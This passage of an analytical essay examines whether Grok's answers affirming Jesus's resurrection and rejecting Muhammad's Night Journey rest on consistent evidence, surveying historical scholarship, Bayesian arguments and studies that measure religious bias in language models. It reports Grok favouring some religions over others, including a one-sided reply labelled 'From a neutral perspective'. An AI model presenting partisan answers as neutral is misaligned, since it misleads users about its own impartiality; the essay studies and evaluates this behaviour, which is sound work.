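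Josephus finished his *Jewish Antiquities* in AD 93 or 94. The passage Grok cited (20.9.1) describes events in AD 62, after one Roman governor had died and before the next arrived. The high priest Ananus used the gap to bring several men before a council and have them stoned. Josephus identifies one of them, James, as the brother of Jesus "who was called Christ". Josephus came from a priestly family in Jerusalem and was about 25 at the time, so he could have known about the killing without relying on Christians. Probe Ministries, a group that defends Christianity, cites the biblical scholar F. F. Bruce on how well Josephus's description of James fits Paul's phrase in Galatians. The match carries some weight because Paul thought Jesus was the Messiah and Josephus did not, yet both knew of a brother called James.

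The oldest surviving Greek manuscripts of the *Antiquities* date from the eleventh century, and Christian monks copied them, so a copyist could have added the reference. Most scholars think this didn't happen, partly because a Christian would have been more likely to write "Jesus the Christ" than "called Christ". Richard Carrier, an American historian, argues that Josephus meant a different Jesus. A few lines later Josephus reports that Jesus son of Damneus replaced Ananus as high priest. Carrier thinks the James whom Ananus had killed was this man's brother, and that the words about Christ began as a reader's note in the margin. But Josephus would then have mentioned a Jesus without saying which one, though the name was very common, and given the father's name only at the second mention. Few specialists have accepted the theory. Nir (2026), in *John the Baptist, Jesus, and Other New Testament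 Figures in Josephus’ Writings*, reviewed the arguments without taking a side and allowed that Christians may have altered the James passage.

In *Annals* 15.44, written in about AD 116, Tacitus says that Nero blamed the Christians for the fire that burned much of Rome in AD 64, and that Pontius Pilate had executed their founder, Christ, in the reign of Tiberius. Specialists on Tacitus accept the passage as genuine. Tacitus calls Christianity a "most mischievous superstition", a phrase that a Christian forger is unlikely to have written.

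Nobody knows where Tacitus got his information. The Biblical Archaeology Society argues that he was well placed to hear such claims and would have wanted to verify them. He belonged to the college of priests that supervised foreign cults in Rome, which gave him a reason to look into Christianity. However, he calls Pilate a procurator, while an inscription from Pilate's time gives his title as prefect, so Tacitus was probably not copying an official record. He may have been repeating what Christians told people about themselves, perhaps through his friend Pliny, who interrogated some of them in about AD 111. In that case, his account shows what an educated Roman believed but adds little independent support.

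Grok's summary, which Christianity Daily quoted as "multiple independent near-contemporary sources", therefore somewhat overstates the evidence. Paul is near-contemporary, but Josephus wrote about sixty years after the crucifixion, and Tacitus wrote about 85 years after it and may not be independent. The earlier phrase, "strong contemporary attestation", is wrong, as Grok's later concession implies. Pilate does have attestation from his own lifetime, since the inscription dates from his term of office, and Philo of Alexandria, who lived through that term, wrote about him. Hardly any villager from Galilee has left a comparable trace, so the lack of one for Jesus is weak evidence that he did not exist.

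Historians who accept that Jesus existed rely more on Paul's letters and the Gospels than on Josephus and Tacitus. They treat the letters and Gospels as ordinary ancient documents that may mix fact with legend. One of their main arguments is that Christians had little reason to invent a crucified Messiah. Most Jews who hoped for a Messiah expected him to win, and Paul admitted that the crucifixion was a "stumbling block" to Jews. John Dominic Crossan, a scholar who does not believe that Jesus's corpse came back to life, considers the crucifixion as certain as anything in ancient history can be. Grok was right that Jesus existed, and the user who told it there was no evidence was wrong.

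### The longer passage in Josephus

The *Antiquities* also contains a longer passage about Jesus (18.3.3), the Testimonium Flavianum, which Grok prudently did not cite. In the surviving Greek text, Josephus calls Jesus a wise man, "if it be lawful to call him a man", declares that "He was the Christ" and reports that he appeared to his followers alive on the third day. These are surprising claims from a Jew who never became Christian. Posen Library's *Testimonium Flavianum of Josephus* lists four main scholarly views: Josephus wrote all of it, Christians added a few phrases that are easy to remove, Christians rewrote a short original so thoroughly that its tone changed, or Josephus wrote none of it. Since the late twentieth century, most scholars have thought that he wrote at least part.

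Schmidt's *Josephus and Jesus* reopened the question in 2025 by arguing that the passage is genuine and that modern readers have mistaken its tone. Jerome's late fourth-century Latin translation has "was believed to be the Christ", and later Syriac versions are similar. Schmidt infers that Josephus originally wrote that Jesus "was called the Christ". The Greek verb for "appeared" can also mean "seemed", so the line about the third day may mean only that Jesus seemed to his followers to be alive. Elsewhere Josephus uses very similar words about an impostor who pretended to be King Herod's son and whose victims received his claims "with pleasure". Thellman found the argument convincing in a 2026 review for an evangelical journal, *T. C. Schmidt. Josephus and Jesus*. By Thellman's count, the Greek text has 89 words today, and Schmidt would restore only two.

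Ken Olson's work weakens one of Schmidt's arguments. According to Thellman, Schmidt thinks a Christian is unlikely to have inserted *paradoxos*, the word behind "wonderful" where Josephus calls Jesus "a doer of wonderful works". In *A Eusebian Reading of the Testimonium Flavianum*, Olson found that Eusebius, the fourth-century bishop who is the first writer known to quote the passage, used that word and its relatives for miracle-working more than a hundred times. Eusebius used the whole phrase ten times outside the passage, usually about Jesus, and apart from the passage itself, no surviving Greek text before him contains it. Olson concludes that Eusebius either composed the passage or rewrote it beyond recovery. The count does not prove forgery, since Eusebius may have read the phrase in Josephus and liked it, but it does show that at least one early Christian used the word readily.

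Schmidt makes the bolder claim that Josephus knew people who had attended Jesus's trial. Steve Mason, a specialist on Josephus, examined both arguments in *The Historical Jesus* (2026). He thought scholars must take the case for authenticity seriously but found that the claims about eyewitnesses do not explain the evidence well. Nir still considers the passage the most suspect of the three in which Josephus mentions figures from the New Testament.

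The dispute over the passage has limited bearing on the resurrection, because Schmidt defends the passage by translating it in less Christian terms. In his translation, Josephus reported that the followers of Jesus thought they had seen him alive. That would be valuable as an outside report of what they believed, but it would not make Josephus a witness to the resurrection or mean that he believed in it.

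### The case that Jesus rose

The best evidence for Grok's evening reply is in another of Paul's letters, written to the Christians of Corinth in about AD 54. Paul reminds them of a tradition he had "received" and passed on. In this tradition, Christ died for human sins, was buried, rose on the third day, and appeared to Peter, the Twelve, more than 500 believers at once, James, and all the apostles. Paul adds that Christ then appeared to him too (1 Corinthians 15:3–8).

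The formal wording suggests that much of this is older than the letter. Many scholars think Paul learned it within a few years of the crucifixion, quite possibly from Peter and James during the visit he describes in Galatians. So the verses Grok cited to show that Jesus existed also help the argument for the resurrection, though Grok did not use them that way. Even Gerd Lüdemann, an atheist New Testament scholar, dated the main elements of the tradition to within three years of the crucifixion. That leaves little time for a legend to grow slowly, although it does not rule out a mistake at the beginning.

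Gary Habermas, an American philosopher and apologist, argues for the resurrection from what he calls "minimal facts", meaning facts that most specialists accept, including many who reject the resurrection. They include the Roman crucifixion of Jesus and the experiences his disciples had soon afterwards, which they took to be meetings with him. Paul, who was persecuting Christians, became one after an experience of his own. James, who according to the Gospels did not believe in his brother while Jesus was alive, later led the church in Jerusalem. Paul and James are important to the argument because neither had been a devoted follower who might have longed to see Jesus again.

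Habermas treats the empty tomb more cautiously. In a 2005 survey of publications since 1975, he reported that about three-quarters of the scholars who discussed it accepted at least one argument in its favour. The survey covered people who chose to write about the subject, many of them theologians with a stake in it, so it is a poor guide to what historians in general think.

The philosopher William Lane Craig defends the empty tomb more directly. Women discover it in all four Gospels. Josephus wrote that courts should not accept women as witnesses, and Craig argues that anyone inventing the story would have chosen men. The disciples also preached the resurrection in Jerusalem, where their opponents could have tried to produce the body. Matthew mentions a rumour among Jews that the disciples had stolen the body, which would have been a strange accusation if it was still there.

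N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former Anglican bishop, asked in *The Resurrection of the Son of God* (2003) why the disciples described their experience as resurrection. Many Jews expected God to raise the dead together at the end of history, but not to raise one man ahead of everyone else. When the Romans killed other leaders whom some Jews had taken for the Messiah, the leaders' followers gave up or found someone new. Wright argues that an empty tomb alone would have suggested a grave robbery and sightings alone a ghost, but that together they would explain why the disciples reached such an unusual conclusion. He considers both the empty tomb and the disciples' meetings with Jesus about as certain as the death of the emperor Augustus in AD 14.

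Most sceptics agree that something happened to convince the disciples. They disagree with Wright mainly about what it was.

### Visions, burial and the argument from miracles

Bart Ehrman, an agnostic historian of early Christianity, thinks a few disciples had visions of Jesus and persuaded the others. In *How Jesus Became God* (2014) he doubts that Jesus was buried in a known tomb. The Romans usually left crucified bodies on their crosses or threw them into common graves, as part of the punishment. Paul mentions a burial but no tomb. The oldest surviving account of an empty tomb is in the Gospel of Mark, from about forty years after the crucifixion. In Mark's earliest manuscripts, the women who find the tomb empty run away and tell nobody, and the book ends before anyone sees the risen Jesus.

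Archaeologists have weakened part of this argument. In 1968 they excavated a family tomb in Jerusalem and found the heel bone of a man named Yehohanan with an iron nail still through it, so at least one crucifixion victim from about the time of Jesus received a proper burial. Josephus also wrote that Jews took care to bury crucified men before sunset. Jesus could therefore have been buried, though it is uncertain whether his followers knew where.

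Dale Allison is a more awkward critic for apologists because he is a Christian who leans towards accepting the empty tomb. In *The Resurrection of Jesus* (2021) he compares the appearances with reports from other times and places, including visions of the Virgin Mary and encounters with people who have recently died. Bereaved people commonly report such encounters. In 1971 the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees published interviews with 293 widows and widowers, almost half of whom said they had felt, seen or heard their dead husband or wife. About 14% of the 293 said they had seen them. Most of these people were not mentally ill, and many had never told anyone. Allison thinks historical evidence alone cannot settle what the disciples saw, and that people will usually decide based on their wider beliefs about God and the world.

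Wright answers that people in the ancient world also knew about visions of the dead, and took them as a sign that the person was dead. A widow who sees her dead husband does not normally claim that his grave is empty. Grief also explains Peter's experience better than Paul's, since Paul was not mourning Jesus, and it does not easily explain an appearance to 500 people at once. But the only early record of that event is one sentence by Paul, which gives no place, date or names. Paul invites his readers to check by noting that most of the 500 were still alive, but few people in Corinth could have travelled to Judaea to ask them.

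Paul is the only person known to have left a first-hand written account of seeing the risen Jesus, and he describes the experience very briefly. He uses the same Greek verb for it as for the appearances to Peter and the others. In Acts, a later book, he sees a light and hears a voice. If the other appearances were like his, they may have been visions. Defenders of the resurrection reply that in the Gospels of Luke and John the disciples touch Jesus or eat with him, although both Gospels date from at least a generation after Paul's conversion.

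David Hume's 1748 argument applies to any miracle. He held that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. The evidence that dead people stay dead is about as uniform as evidence gets, whereas people who report marvels are often mistaken or dishonest. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Hume thought no report had come close to meeting this test.

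The minister and mathematician Richard Price replied that people rightly believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony. If a newspaper reports the winning number correctly 99% of the time in a lottery with a million tickets, a reader should be 99% confident in the number it prints, even though that number had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Price was right that a report can be credible even when the event was very improbable beforehand. But his example works because a careless printer could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers and had no reason to pick this one. Reports of a resurrection are different because grieving followers had a strong motive to conclude specifically that their leader was alive.

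Believers also object to Hume that, if God exists and had a reason to raise Jesus, the fact that ordinary people stay dead is a poor guide to whether Jesus did. This seems fair, but it makes much of the argument depend on whether God exists and what God would want, rather than on first-century history.

Ehrman made a version of Hume's point when he debated Craig in 2006. He argued that historians can only establish what probably happened, and that a miracle is by definition the least probable event. Craig was right about the mathematics when he answered that Ehrman had considered how improbable a resurrection was beforehand but left out how well it explains the evidence.

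### What the probabilities depend on

The Bayes factor measures how strongly the evidence supports the resurrection, and it multiplies the odds a person gave the resurrection before considering that evidence. A factor of 1,000 would raise a probability of 50% to 99.9%, but it would raise a probability of one in a million to only about 0.1%.

Timothy and Lydia McGrew, two philosophers who defend the resurrection, argued in 2009 that the real factor is enormously larger. They assigned 100 to the women's report of the tomb and the risen Jesus, 1,000 to each of thirteen male witnesses, and 1,000 to Paul's conversion. Multiplying these gives

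$$10^2 \times (10^3)^{13} \times 10^3 = 10^{44}$$

They did not estimate the resurrection's prior probability, but they noted that a factor this size would raise even a prior of $10^{-40}$ to more than 99.9%.

Nearly all of that number comes from multiplying the thirteen men together, which is valid only if their testimonies are independent both on the assumption that Jesus rose and on the assumption that he did not. The men knew each other, travelled together and shared a loss. If Peter had a vision and convinced his friends, their testimony would add much less than his. Let $c$ be the probability that, without a resurrection, some shared cause would have produced all thirteen testimonies. Then the probability of the testimonies without a resurrection is at least $c$, and the factor for the group cannot exceed $1/c$. If $c$ is one in a thousand, the limit is 1,000, however many witnesses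 there are. The McGrews' figure of $10^{39}$ for the group requires $c$ to be no more than one in $10^{39}$, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of anything about a group of people in the ancient world.

The McGrews considered this objection. They argued that people facing death for a shared mistake tend to abandon it, because each has a pressing reason to think again, so treating the men as independent might even understate the case. The argument has some force for witnesses who faced execution, but Sean McDowell, a Christian scholar who studied the deaths of the apostles, found strong evidence of martyrdom for only a few of them, such as Peter, Paul and the two leaders named James. The calculation also assumes that the accounts in the Gospels and Acts are broadly reliable. Apart from Paul, none of these people left a statement whose authorship scholars generally accept,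 so historians dispute even what they testified to.

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a probability of about 97% in *The Resurrection of God Incarnate* (2003) with a far smaller factor. He began with an even chance that God exists, based on arguments about the universe that he had made elsewhere. He then gave an even chance that God, if real, would become human to share people's suffering, atone for their sins and teach them. Together these give the incarnation a starting probability of one in four. He judged the evidence, which includes the kind of life Jesus led as well as the reports that he rose, to have a one in ten chance of existing if God had become human and one in a thousand if not. So

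$$\frac{\tfrac14 \times \tfrac1{10}}{\tfrac14 \times \tfrac1{10} + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac1{1000}} \approx 0.97$$

Swinburne's Bayes factor is 100, a tiny fraction of the McGrews' figure. It yields 97% because he starts from odds of one to three. With the odds of one in a million used above, the same factor would leave a probability of about 0.01%. An atheist will reject Swinburne's assumption of an even chance that God exists. A Jew who is certain that God exists, but nearly certain that God would never become human, will also find his starting odds far too high.

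Nobody has found a neutral way to choose the starting odds, which is the main reason informed people read the same few pages of Paul and reach opposite conclusions. This also makes Grok's "Yes" harder to defend. Grok presented its answer as following from the Bible and the historical evidence and gave no starting odds, though its conclusion depended on them as much as Swinburne's did. A chatbot could truthfully report that the evidence makes the resurrection more probable, but whether it is probable enough to affirm depends on beliefs about God that ancient historians cannot supply.

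### From the resurrection to the Son of God

Grok moved from the tomb and the appearances to "Jesus is the Son of God" in a single sentence. Even if the resurrection were certain, it would not establish that by itself. In John's Gospel, Jesus raises Lazarus from the dead, and nobody concludes that Lazarus is divine. Christians point out that Lazarus would die again, while Jesus rose to a life that cannot end. But they also expect God to raise the faithful to endless life, without making them divine in the way they believe Jesus is.

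Apologists usually link the resurrection to the belief that Jesus is the Son of God by arguing that he claimed divine authority, that this would have been blasphemy if false, and that God would not have raised a blasphemer. The resurrection then counts as God's endorsement of his claim. This is a reasonable argument for someone who already believes in a God who acts in history and would not let people be misled on such a scale, but historical evidence about a tomb cannot establish what God would allow.

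The argument also depends on what Jesus claimed about himself. In John he says that he and the Father are one. Most scholars think John was the last of the four Gospels and doubt that its long speeches record his actual words. In Mark he asks a man, "Why do you call me good?" and says that only God is good. Ehrman concludes that Jesus thought he was the Messiah but not God. Larry Hurtado, a historian of early Christian worship, showed that Christians were honouring Jesus alongside God soon after the crucifixion, perhaps within a few years. This worship is good evidence of what early Christians believed, but it is less direct evidence of what Jesus taught them.

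Doubt about this step lowers the final probability even for someone who is confident about the resurrection. A person who is 90% sure that Jesus rose, and who thinks there is a 50% chance that he is divine if he did, should be about 45% sure that he both rose and is divine. Swinburne's calculation also relies on theological premises, but he builds them into the starting odds as God's reasons for becoming human. His 97% is therefore already a figure for the incarnation and does not drop in this way.

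Pinchas Lapide, an Orthodox Jewish scholar of the New Testament, accepted the resurrection but did not think Jesus was the Son of God in the Christian sense or the Messiah of the Jews. In a book first published in German in 1977, he argued that only a real event could have turned a frightened and defeated group of disciples into a confident movement within days. He saw nothing un-Jewish in believing that God had raised Jesus, since the prophets Elijah and Elisha bring dead children back to life in the Hebrew Bible. He saw Jesus as a faithful Jew through whom God brought other nations to worship the God of Israel. Lapide remained an Orthodox Jew until his death in 1997.

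## Whether Grok judged all religions by the same standard

Grok affirmed the resurrection and, less than four hours later, rejected Muhammad's Night Journey. Christianity Daily reported that Grok relied partly on the Bible for its "Yes" but objected in its "No" that the journey rests "solely on Islamic texts" without independent corroboration. But every surviving account of the empty tomb comes from a Christian text.

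Grok is accused of demanding a kind of evidence from Islam that it did not demand from Christianity. Giving different answers about the two religions is not unfair in itself, just as a judge can convict one defendant and acquit another under the same law when the evidence differs.

### What the Night Journey is

Qur'an 17:1 praises God for taking his servant by night from the Sacred Mosque to the Farthest Mosque, to show him some of God's signs. Muslims understand the servant to be Muhammad, the Sacred Mosque to be in Mecca, and the Farthest Mosque to be the site of the old Jewish Temple in Jerusalem. The verse does not name Muhammad or Jerusalem, or mention an animal or an ascent.

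Those details come from the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. In the ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, Muhammad travels on Buraq, a white animal larger than a donkey and smaller than a mule. In an early biography, it has wings. He then rises through seven heavens, where he meets Adam, Jesus, Moses and Abraham, among others. God commands fifty prayers a day. Moses thinks people will not manage that and keeps sending Muhammad back to ask for fewer until five remain, the number Muslims still pray each day. IslamOnline's *The Prophet’s Night Journey* (2022) places the journey in what historians call the Year of Grief, around AD 620, when Muhammad's wife Khadija died.

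Most Sunni scholars have held that Muhammad travelled awake and in his body. Ibn Ishaq, his eighth-century biographer, also attributed to Aisha, Muhammad's later wife, the view that his body stayed where it was and God took his spirit. Al-Tabari, a historian and commentator who died in 923, objected that a spirit needs no animal to ride and that the Meccans would not have mocked a man for having a dream. Some modern Muslims still prefer to see the journey as a vision.

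The difference matters for Grok's test because other people might remember a man's physical visit to Jerusalem, but nobody else can confirm a vision. Grok treated the journey as a physical event when it objected that outside evidence was missing, as Chad Felix Greene had in his question.

### The argument that this is a double standard

Grok's objection to Muhammad's night journey, that it rests solely on Islamic texts, also applies to the resurrection. The empty tomb and the appearances rest solely on Christian texts, and Josephus and Tacitus offer no independent support for either. Yet Grok counted the Christian texts as evidence for the resurrection and treated the Islamic texts as a reason to doubt the journey.

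The age of the texts does not explain the difference. Most historians think the Qur'an had roughly its present wording by about 650, some thirty years after the traditional date of Muhammad's night journey. Mark's account of the empty tomb dates from about forty years after the crucifixion. Only the fuller story of the journey in the hadith is much later.

Muslim tradition also contains a kind of corroboration. Muhammad reportedly described Jerusalem correctly when the Meccans challenged him to, and told them about caravans he had passed, which then arrived as he had said. These stories and Matthew's story that guards watched the tomb of Jesus all fail Grok's test because believers recorded them.

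Grok had once applied this test to Christianity, in the exchange under Pastor Kyle's post, where it objected that the resurrection lacked independent corroboration. If Grok had repeated that objection in October, it would have treated the two religions alike.

### How far the Christian reply reaches

Christians can answer that the resurrection has more witnesses, including Paul, who had once opposed Christianity, and the people he listed, such as Peter and James. Every detailed report of the Night Journey goes back to Muhammad, the only person who claimed to have been there, so the companions who repeated the story don't count as additional witnesses.

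Islam has famous former opponents too. According to tradition, Umar, the second caliph, had set out to kill Muhammad before converting, but he did not claim to have seen Muhammad's Night Journey. A Muslim may reply that God himself reports the journey in the Qur'an, but that persuades only people who already accept the Qur'an.

So a historian could consistently give the resurrection more credit than the Night Journey. But Grok asked for "independent" corroboration rather than counting witnesses. Two sources can be independent because neither depends on the other, or because one comes from outside the religion. The resurrection is fairly well corroborated in the first sense, although Matthew and Luke drew on Mark, and Paul had talked to Peter. Neither miracle is corroborated in the second sense, which is the only one that "solely on Islamic texts" can refer to. Paul's letters don't count as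 outside sources, because he was a Christian by the time he wrote them.

A Christian could fairly object that this is a bad test for any religion. A person who met the risen Jesus and was convinced would become a Christian, so anything they wrote would be a Christian text. That is a good reason not to use the test against Christianity, and it applies equally to Islam.

If Grok counted witnesses instead, it would have to take some other Islamic miracles more seriously. Many Muslims believe that God split the moon in two as a sign to the Meccans (Qur'an 54:1). The hadith include reports from two named witnesses: Ibn Mas'ud, a companion of Muhammad who said he was present, and Jubayr ibn Mut'im, then a pagan opponent of Muhammad, who converted years later. Christians can reply that the hadith collections are late and that people across Asia should have noticed a split moon. Those are sensible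 objections, but similar ones apply to Matthew's report that dead saints walked into Jerusalem and appeared to many people, an event no other early writer mentions.

The ascent to heaven in 2 Corinthians 12 is a much closer New Testament counterpart to the Night Journey than the resurrection is. Paul describes a man, almost certainly himself, who was caught up to the third heaven, "whether in the body or out of the body I do not know". Like the Night Journey, the story rests on one man's word and leaves open whether the journey was physical or spiritual. If Grok affirmed Paul's ascent and denied Muhammad's, it could not justify the difference by the number of witnesses. No report shows anyone asking Grok about Paul's ascent.

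### Jesus and the Buddha

Grok said that Jesus is king over the Buddha too. This is a claim about rank, so no inscription or Roman historian could confirm it. It comes from Christian scripture, and The Christian Post did not quote Grok giving any evidence for it. By the standard Grok applied to the Night Journey, the claim would rest solely on Christian texts.

Buddhist texts instead rank the Buddha above the gods. They call him the "teacher of gods and humans", and in a well-known story the god Brahma kneels before him and begs him to teach. A chatbot that relied on those texts as Grok relied on the Bible could state that the Buddha stands above every god, including the one Christians worship.

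The best Christian defence is that the claim about the Buddha follows from the resurrection. In Matthew, the risen Jesus says that God has given him all authority in heaven and on earth, which would include authority over the Buddha. But then the claim cannot be more probable than the resurrection, and it also assumes that Jesus said this and that it is true. If the user asked what Christians believe about Jesus and the Buddha, Grok's answer was accurate and needs no defence.

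### What researchers have measured

A few replies on one day could differ by chance or because the questions differed. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment behind the university consortium's finding that Grok favoured Catholics and Protestants. They told each of 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and felt drawn towards another, then asked for its thoughts. Only the religions changed between prompts. The 14 religions formed 182 ordered pairs, so the 20 models gave 3,640 replies in total.

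GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. On a sample of 28 replies, 88% of its scores fell within a point of the consensus of six human raters. For each religion $r$, the researchers took the average score when users wanted to join it, $J_r$, and when they wanted to leave it, $L_r$. A model's asymmetry over all $R$ religions is

$$\text{Asymmetry} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|J_r - L_r\right|$$

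A model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would score 0. If a model averaged 6 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it, that religion would add 3 to the sum.

All 20 models treated religions unevenly, and Grok 4.20 was the most uneven by a clear margin. Grok recommended Catholic contemplative prayer to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism and warned against "spiritual tourism", a reply that scored 2. When a Buddhist was drawn to Catholicism, it called the user brave and suggested that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace", which scored 7. Grok introduced part of the second reply with "From a neutral perspective".

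Deseret News (2026) reported that Grok was also strongly negative towards Hindus, Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses. That fits the October replies, but other results fit less well. All 20 models favoured Catholicism, so Grok was unusual only in how strongly it did so. Unlike several rivals, Grok 4.20 also encouraged people to join atheism and agnosticism more than to leave them, which a Christian evangelist would be unlikely to do. Grok 4.20 and a Mistral model came first in the consortium's test of whether models mention religion when people ask for everyday advice, but a model can mention religion readily and still treat religions unequally.

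The study measured encouragement to convert, not whether Grok would call a religion true. Grok could discourage a conversion for family reasons without rejecting the new religion's beliefs. The October replies also probably came from a newer model than the one tested. However, the finding seems fairly robust to changes in phrasing. When the researchers replaced "feeling drawn" with "I have decided", or mentioned a supportive family, the relative positions of the religions did not change drastically, though this check covered only four religions and three models, none of them Grok.

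Israelsen and colleagues don't claim that every asymmetry is bias. Judaism traditionally discourages converts, and Jehovah's Witnesses often shun people who leave, so a good adviser might mention those facts. David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, was blunter in an interview with Sinai and Synapses, an American organisation concerned with religion and science. He thought a model could defensibly be cautious about all conversions or supportive of all of them, but "it's that unevenness that is not defensible". His principle is too strict for Jehovah's Witnesses but seems right for Catholicism and Buddhism, whose rules about joining or leaving wouldn't justify a five-point gap.

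In 2021 researchers found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mentioned violence in 66% of its continuations of a prompt about Muslims, against 5% to 15% for other religious groups. Wingate said that companies have since greatly reduced that kind of bias. In the conversion study, the average scores for joining and leaving Sunni and Shia Islam were close to equal. Those averages cover 20 models, however, and Grok's own scores may differ. The average scores for Buddhism were also nearly equal, but Grok strongly disfavoured it.

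*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of religious framing in financial advice, describes a 2024 experiment by Demidova and colleagues in which models wrote debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian. This experiment is closer to the October question than advice about conversion is, because a debate can have a winner. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when four models had to supply a person's religion, they tended to choose "Christian" or "unaffiliated" and seldom chose Hindu, Jewish or Muslim. A model with that tendency may interpret "fake gods" in the Christian sense without having any view about which gods are real.

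### Benchmarks that Christians marked

In The Gospel Coalition's 2025 comparison, Grok 4 scored 52 out of 100 and came fifth of seven. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity scored 64 each, Gemini 2.5 Flash 61, GPT-4o 59, Claude 4 Sonnet 50 and Meta's Llama 40.

The seven Christian scholars who marked the answers also edited the marking guides. A score of 65 meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, and 80 meant that it reflected The Gospel Coalition's statement of faith and historic Protestant creeds. No chatbot reached an average of 65. The Gospel Coalition called Grok 4 the strangest of the seven chatbots. Grok cited X and Reddit, often discussed agnostic or sceptical views at length, and typically wrote that the questions had no satisfactory or scientific answer.

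These scores measure how closely a chatbot's answers match Christian teaching. A chatbot that gave equal space to Christians, Muslims and Jews would lose marks, and a panel of imams could rank the same answers very differently. Grok's "Yes" of 1 October would probably have scored well, but a high score on this measure would be little evidence of fairness between religions.

Gloo, an American technology company that works with churches, gave 20 models two scores in its *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), one for supporting human flourishing in general and another for doing so from a Christian point of view. Every leading model scored lower on the Christian standard. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 fell furthest, by 22 points, while GPT-5.1 fell by between 15 and 17. When Gloo repeated the exercise for its *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), the models still did worse on the Christian standard,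 most of all on questions of faith.

*Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the Gospel Coalition's second benchmark, came out in French on 4 October 2026, three days after the picture. It tested 46 models and added questions about ethics, such as whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it. The average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5, but it rose to 3.9 when the question included words such as "in Christianity". The models could evidently give the Christian answers but often did so only when asked for them. Adding "in Islam" to the same questions, and having Muslim scholars mark the replies, would show whether models represent Islam equally well on request.

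### A test that exchanges the religion

Israelsen and colleagues' method would also work for questions about whether religious claims are true. A researcher would ask Grok "Do you affirm that…?" about a central claim of each of five faiths, and add "On what evidence?" The researcher would repeat each question many times, starting a new conversation each time.

| Faith | Claim |
|---|---|
| Christianity | God raised Jesus from the dead |
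| Islam | God revealed the Qur'an to Muhammad |
| Judaism | God gave the Torah to Moses at Sinai |
| Hinduism | Krishna is God in human form |
| Buddhism | The Buddha freed himself from rebirth |

The claims being compared are not exact equivalents. Many Hindus worship Krishna as the supreme God, but others would choose a different claim to represent their religion. Jews describe the revelation at Sinai as witnessed by a whole people, while the Buddha's awakening took place in one man's mind. An honest judge might therefore reach different verdicts on these claims, so the researcher must also compare the evidence Grok demands for each.

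Raters could read each reply with the names removed, so that "the Bible" and "the Qur'an" both became "the scripture". They would record whether Grok accepted the scripture as evidence or dismissed it for lacking outside support. If Grok accepted it in 80 of 100 replies about Jesus but in 10 of 100 about Muhammad, that would be strong evidence of a double standard, even if Grok had denied both claims. If the figures were 15 and 10, Grok would be treating the two scriptures much alike.

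The questions also have to match in tone. On 1 October, one user paraphrased a Christian creed, while Greene singled out a winged creature, so their questions differed in both religion and tone. A fair counterpart to Greene's question would ask whether Grok affirms Jesus as the Son of God who sent demons into a herd of pigs. The counterpart to the creed would be the Muslim profession of faith, that there is no god but God and Muhammad is his messenger. Asking all four questions would separate Grok's treatment of each religion from its tendency to give users the answer they seem to expect.

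Asking Grok about the Book of Mormon would also test whether it really values named witnesses. Eleven men signed statements, printed with the book in 1830, that they had seen the golden plates from which Joseph Smith said he translated it. Several of them later broke with Smith, yet historians know of no clear retraction by the three who said an angel had shown them the plates. Unlike most of the resurrection accounts, the statements are first-hand and date from the witnesses' own lifetimes. If Grok dismissed them while accepting the resurrection because of its witnesses, it would need to give users another reason for treating the two differently.
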